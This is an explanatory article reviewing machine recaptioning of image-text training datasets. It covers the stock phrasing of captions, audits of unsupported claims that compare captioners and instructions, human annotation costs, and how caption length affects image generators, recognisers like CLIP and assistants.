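A captioning model's habits appear in every caption it writes, and one dataset can contain hundreds of millions of those captions. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these habits in public datasets. In PixelProse, 100% of the captions began with a stock phrase such as "The image shows", as did 99.98% in PD12M. PixelProse's makers had told their captioner to start with "This image displays:". People would rarely begin a prompt for an image generator that way.

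Stock openings are easy to find and remove, but other repetition is harder to spot. These openings almost never appear in Li and colleagues' dataset, Recap-DataComp-1B, yet 28% of its captions start with one of the same 100 five-word sequences.

The audit also checked the captions' claims against the images. Long captions contain more claims, so the researchers cut every caption to its first 64 words. A large version of Qwen3.5 listed the separate claims in what remained, such as an object, its colour or the direction of the light. Two models, the same Qwen and Google's Gemma 4, then judged whether the image supported each claim. This check covered about 5,000 captions from each set.

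The researchers were also auditing their own work. They had written new captions for about 490 million images, using an instruction to write as a user writes a prompt, starting with the main subject and ending with the camera's framing. Their captions did best in all four comparisons across datasets. These comparisons changed the captioner and the instruction together, so the researchers ran a further test in which the same captioner also followed Li and colleagues' instruction. Putting the results for DataComp images side by side separates the two effects:

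| Captioner and instruction | Supported claims per caption, Qwen / Gemma | Unsupported share of claims, Qwen / Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' captioner and instruction | 8.5 / 8.0 | 17.7% / 21.9% |
| Qwen3.5, same instruction | 10.6 / 10.1 | 2.6% / 5.7% |
| Qwen3.5, new instruction | 13.9 / 13.1 | 3.6% / 8.0% |

The newer captioner accounts for all of the fall in unsupported claims. About one claim in five was wrong or unsupported in 2024, compared with between one in 40 and one in 17 with a 2026 model. The samples differed slightly, but the drop is far too large for that to explain.

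Changing only the instruction added 3.0 to 3.6 supported claims per caption across the two datasets tested. It also increased the number of unsupported claims per caption, from 0.3 to about 0.5 by Qwen's count and from 0.6 to about 1.2 by Gemma's. These figures are the unsupported share multiplied by the number of claims.

The 64-word limit also favours the new instruction. On the Conceptual 12M images, captions averaged 328 words under the old instruction and 187 under the new one, so the limit removed four fifths of the old captions' text and two thirds of the new captions' text. An instruction that puts the main content first will do well on this test even if the full captions contain no more information. This may be the right test for image generators that use only the start of a caption, but it is less fair for models that use all of it.

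Oh and colleagues support their own captions partly with a check by people who didn't know which captions they were judging. These people found that the image contradicted the claim in none of 111 judgements for the new captions, compared with 6 of 39 for PixelProse. The two judge models agreed with people about 84% of the time, though on only 43 claims. This supports the ranking more than the exact error rates. The audit did not involve training an image generator on any of the captions, and it covered only what captions state, not what they leave out.

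A captioner can also spread social bias. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (2024), Hirota and colleagues warn that enriching captions in this way increases both gender bias and invented content. A 50-word caption has more room than a ten-word one for guesses about someone's gender or mood. Nguyen and colleagues are concerned that a model trained on such captions may amplify the captioner's biases and pass them on in the captions it writes.

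Developers disagree on whether to reduce a captioner's uniformity or make use of it. *MONET* uses four captioners because a single one narrows the range of prompts that an image generator can handle. One writes short captions much like users' prompts, and the other three write long ones. Their captions for a diagram of a plant show that they also make different mistakes. Gemini's caption correctly describes root hairs as growing from epidermal cells, which form a root's surface, while InternVL3's treats root hair cells and epidermal cells as separate.

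Merchant, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)*. They had a captioner describe each of 19 million images in four numbered sentences, covering the subject, setting, aesthetics and camera in that order. Image generators fine-tuned on these captions followed prompts better than generators fine-tuned on the same sentences in random order, so the gain came from order alone. But users get the full benefit only if they write prompts in the same four parts, and Oh and colleagues count the numbered list as another artificial habit.

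### Asking people instead

Paid annotators can avoid some of these problems. Annotators for PixMo, the caption collection behind Molmo, spoke their descriptions instead of typing them. Talking is faster than typing, and people describing a picture aloud often go on to mention the background or the number of chairs after naming the main subject. PixMo's instructions also called for such details.

Human descriptions avoid repeating details invented by a captioning model, and people can notice things that no captioning model has learned to mention. But when Kamath and colleagues varied the instructions, they found that people still leave things out unless asked for them.

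The main obstacle to human captioning is scale. Oh and colleagues generated captions for about 490 million images in 12,700 hours of processor time, or less than a tenth of a second per image. At one minute per image, people would need about 8 million hours, equivalent to 4,000 people working full-time for a year. Machine captioning isn't always as fast. In *MONET*, recaptioning took about 79% of the 175,000 hours of processor time, or about five seconds per image, which is still far less than a person would need.

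People are therefore more useful for writing example captions than for captioning a whole dataset. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI similarly fine-tuned its captioner on a small set of suitable captions, then used it to caption the remaining images. Errors in such a set matter more because the captioner will repeat them across every image.

### Different captions for different models

An image generator's training captions should resemble the prompts it will receive. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training generators on different mixtures of long and short machine captions. The scores below are from GenEval, which checks whether generated images contain the requested objects, colours and arrangements. Its prompts are short, so the researchers also had a language model expand each one into a paragraph.

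| Long captions in training | Score on short prompts | Score on expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A generator trained only on long captions failed badly on short prompts. Repeating each short prompt 12 times raised its GenEval score from 0.17 to 0.49 without adding information, so much of the failure came from the prompts' length. When a language model expanded the prompts, long captions were clearly better for training. Zeng and colleagues note that GenEval may not match human judgement well, but the drop on short prompts is so large that the pattern is hard to doubt.

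Li and colleagues found the same pattern with their recaptioned data. A generator trained only on machine captions produced slightly less realistic images than one trained on web text when the prompts were MS-COCO's short captions. It was clearly better when their captioner had rewritten the prompts, and GPT-4V's average rating rose from 1.40 to 2.53.

A recogniser like CLIP needs names and short texts at least as much as it needs detail. In *Role-SynthCLIP*, Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025) tried to make captions more varied by having a captioner describe each picture in several roles, including an observer of details, an analyst of composition and someone who responds to its mood. A second model removed captions that didn't fit the picture or the role. With a million images, this raised average retrieval to 77.0%, about 7.5 points above an earlier method that used the same images. Average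 classification accuracy was 69.6%, slightly below the original CLIP's 70.3%. Describing a picture from five points of view still doesn't supply the name of a species if the captioner can't identify it or leaves the name out.

An assistant that answers questions needs some of both. A user may ask where a cup is, what a label says or which building is in the background, so its training text has to cover positions, printed words and names. Developers can use different texts at different stages, so no single caption has to cover everything. A blind reader has different needs, since a detailed description of a gazebo's roof is of little use in an article about sculpture. None of these captioners received the page the image came from, so longer captions alone won't teach a model which details matter on that page.

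### How much web text current models use

Apple still uses a great deal of web text. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) reports over 10 billion image-text pairs from web crawling, after filtering and deduplication, and over 5 billion machine-written captions. Apple says it uses machine captions because web text is short and often leaves out visual details. The report's figures give the size of each collection, not how often it was sampled in training, so web text may have made up more or less than two thirds of the examples drawn from the two.

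Apple made some captions more carefully for later stages of training. Object detectors picked out regions of an image, a captioner described each region separately, and a language model combined the descriptions with the regions' locations. The resulting captions include positions that an ordinary captioner might omit or get wrong. Apple also kept some images with the surrounding text from their original documents, and added a public collection of 294 million images in such context. A model trained on these can learn how an image relates to its page, which separate image-caption pairs don't show.

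Image generators have moved further from web text. DALL-E 3 trained on 5% original text in 2023, and the finished i1 model, released in 2026, trained only on long machine captions. i1 needed a language model to expand short prompts, but with expanded prompts it matched several leading models on five benchmarks.

For many other models, nobody outside the company can tell how much alt text they still learn from. Zeng and colleagues report that developers of leading image generators often release the finished model but not its training data, and that most don't disclose even the sources or the amount. The training data for assistants such as GPT-4o and o1 is not public either.

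A model with no alt text in its training set may still have learned from it indirectly, through the model that captioned its images. BLIP2, which generated the captions for Nguyen and colleagues, had been trained on LAION-400M. Li and colleagues' captioner encodes images with OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to represent images using text that people had put on the web.
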